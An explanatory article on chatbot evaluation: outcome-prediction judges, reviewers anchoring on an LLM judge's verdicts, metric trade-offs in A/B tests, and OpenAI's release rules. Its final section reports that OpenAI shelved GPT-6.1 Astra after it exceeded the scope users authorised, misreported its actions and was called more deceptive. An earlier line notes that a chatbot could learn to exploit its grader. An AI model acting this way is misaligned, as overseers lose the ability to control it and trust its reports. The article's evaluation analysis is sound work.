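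Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, avoid this by leaving the assistant's replies unchanged. The ByteDance researchers used logs from a sales assistant. A model reads a conversation up to the assistant's reply and predicts whether the user's next message or action will show that the problem is resolved. Another model studies the wrong predictions and suggests a small edit to the predictor's written instructions. The edit is kept only if it improves predictions on conversations held back for testing.

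The final instructions contain rules that a developer could use directly. For example, "OK" may mean only that the user has seen the reply, and advice to "adjust the parameter appropriately" is incomplete without a value or a time to check again.

The predictor was right more than 75% of the time on a test set where about half the problems were resolved. On a set where one outcome is much more common, always guessing that outcome could do as well. For example, *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that a model that always picks the new page in published A/B tests of web pages is right about 75–85% of the time.

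Live traffic won't be evenly split between resolved and unresolved problems, though. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 problems are resolved and the predictor is right 75% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 150 of the 200 unresolved problems, but also 200 of the resolved ones, so fewer than half of its warnings would be correct. The warnings would still be useful for choosing which conversations staff should read.

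Users who leave without a clear reaction are a bigger problem. Zhao and Jiang dropped their conversations because guessing what they thought would have added wrong labels, but acknowledge that some may have been dissatisfied. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users react clearly, and 480 of them had their problem solved. The measured success rate would be 80%. If only half of the 400 silent users had theirs solved, the true rate would be 68%. The predictor's training data would also lack examples of replies that make people quietly give up, as the inexperienced users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed tended to do. A company could reduce this bias by contacting a random sample of silent users and asking whether they still need help.

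Zhao and Jiang didn't test whether the learned rules lead to better answers. They recommend using the method to narrow down ideas, then running a human study or an A/B test before release. That seems right, since a chatbot trained to score well on the predictor could learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

### Reviewers who see the machine's verdict first

Many tools show reviewers the judge's verdict and ask them to correct it if necessary. Dietz argues in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that reviewers often then approve the verdict without properly checking it. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a habit psychologists call anchoring.

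In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how seeing GPT-4's suggestions affects people's labels, using 410 online workers. In the main experiment, workers marked which of 20 themes appeared in 200 excerpts from community discussions about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81–87% for workers who saw its suggestions, depending on how the screen displayed them.

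The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate, even though its answers were the same. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed themes and wrongly added ones, was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The number of excerpts labeled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. Workers felt more confident with the suggestions but didn't finish faster.

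Some workers may have noticed themes they would otherwise have missed, and because the labels are so subjective, the experiment can't show which set was better. But a team that wants to check a judge needs labels that don't depend on that judge. Showing every reviewer the same suggestions will also make the reviewers agree more with each other, so kappa could be high even though the labels aren't independent of the judge.

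Expertise doesn't seem to prevent anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in invented criminal cases, with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong advice affected their judgements, and according to Dietz, people who saw the advice first usually followed it even when it was wrong.

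The damage grows if the team uses the reviewers' corrections to improve the judge. Suppose the judge gets 20 of 100 verdicts wrong. Independent reviewers might catch 16 of the mistakes, while anchored reviewers catch only 6. With the anchored reviewers, the judge would appear 94% accurate, and 14 wrong verdicts would go back into its instructions as human-approved examples.

One alternative is to have people grade first. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, two trained assistants labelled 500 chats without seeing the model's labels or knowing which experimental group each customer was in. Their labels agreed closely with the model's, and this agreement means more because they worked independently. In one disagreement, a customer wrote "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?" The model rated the mood as neutral, apparently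 because of the polite greeting, but the human label was less favourable.

Dietz objects that grading first leaves people without support in a hard task. They may overlook something in a long reply or interpret the rubric differently, and their criteria may drift. Dietz would rather have experts list the facts a good answer must contain, then have a model look for them. For the broken lamp, staff might list the refund deadline and who pays for the return. This works well for factual answers, but such a list is hard to write for kindness.

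The furniture shop could have staff grade each conversation before seeing the judge's verdict, then let them revise their grades after seeing it. It should record both grades and use the first to measure the judge. The second may reflect things the reviewer initially missed. A model judge shouldn't see earlier scores either, because *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes how such scores can sway models too.

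### When the signals disagree

Suppose that after a full A/B test the furniture shop has these results:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 78% | 84% |
| Problems solved without staff | 60% | 66% |
| Correct statements about refunds | 97% | 93% |
| Simple average | 78.3 | 81.0 |

A weighted average is easy to calculate and lets a large gain make up for a small loss. The new version wins with equal weights, and would still win unless refund accuracy carried more than 60% of the weight. But if 5,000 conversations a week mention refunds, 200 more customers would get wrong information every week. A friendly tone for everyone else doesn't compensate those customers, and the average doesn't show that the shop has made this trade.

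A minimum standard on each measure prevents it. If the shop requires 95% accuracy on refunds, a new version that falls short fails however much people like it. But accuracy is hard to measure well enough. If staff check 200 replies, the version can make at most 4 mistakes for them to conclude with the usual confidence that it is above 95%. A version that is really 97% accurate would pass that test less than 30% of the time, but would pass more than 90% of the time if staff checked 1,000 replies. Each added standard also gives a good version another chance to fail by bad luck. With ten unrelated standards and a 5% chance of wrongly failing each, about 40% of good versions would fail at least one.

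A human veto can catch problems that nobody thought to measure. For example, a tester might notice that the warmer chatbot says "I'd love to get that sorted for you!" when the shop's policy doesn't allow a refund. Everything it says about refunds could be accurate, and customers could be happy at the time but furious a week later. But testers' hunches are sometimes wrong, and if a veto doesn't require reasons, senior people can use it to block any change they dislike.

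The shop would do best to set minimum standards for the few failures that do serious harm, such as wrong refunds and leaks of private data, and pay for enough human labels to test them properly. It can then choose among the versions that pass by customers' preferences. Any experienced tester should be able to delay a release by writing down what seems wrong, so that the team can test it. If the concern is misleading promises, for example, and staff find none in 50 refused refunds, the release goes ahead, and the mistaken veto has delayed it by a few days.

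### OpenAI's release rules and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced this kind of conflict with its April 2025 GPT-4o update and trusted the A/B tests over its testers' doubts. At the time, a failed safety evaluation could stop a release, but the company used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision. These commitments combine minimum standards with a human veto, but OpenAI didn't specify in them whose doubts are enough to stop a release.

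OpenAI's rules for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, are clearer about who decides. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The advisers can object to a release but can't stop it alone.

OpenAI has since moved some checks earlier. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what people intend and stays within its instructions. This evaluation can block a model even from internal use. In its account of the model's development, OpenAI also says it paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, partly to strengthen alignment training.

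On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that the model was meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and one of whether it reported its actions properly. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model didn't check back for further directions.

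The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits OpenAI's 2025 commitment, which lists deception as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI also held to a minimum standard even though this meant giving up a planned release just before its annual developer conference. But the model failed tests that OpenAI had already built, so the decision doesn't show what the company would do in a harder case like the one in 2025, where the measurements look good and only the testers are uneasy.

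Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it, because companies lose customers when they hold a model back and competitors may be less careful. Jackson wants governments to assess whether models are safe enough to release. That argument is strong for models that might deceive people or exceed their authority, but much weaker for a chatbot that is merely too chatty. Jackson also reports that OpenAI will keep using the same base model for later versions, so the company has rejected only this version.

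Outsiders can't check much of this. OpenAI has named the signals it considers, but it hasn't published how much weight each one gets in training or in a release decision. It also hasn't published how often it has released a model despite testers' objections, which would be the best evidence of whether their doubts now count for more. Companies rarely publish actual numbers, though Meta has said it treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.
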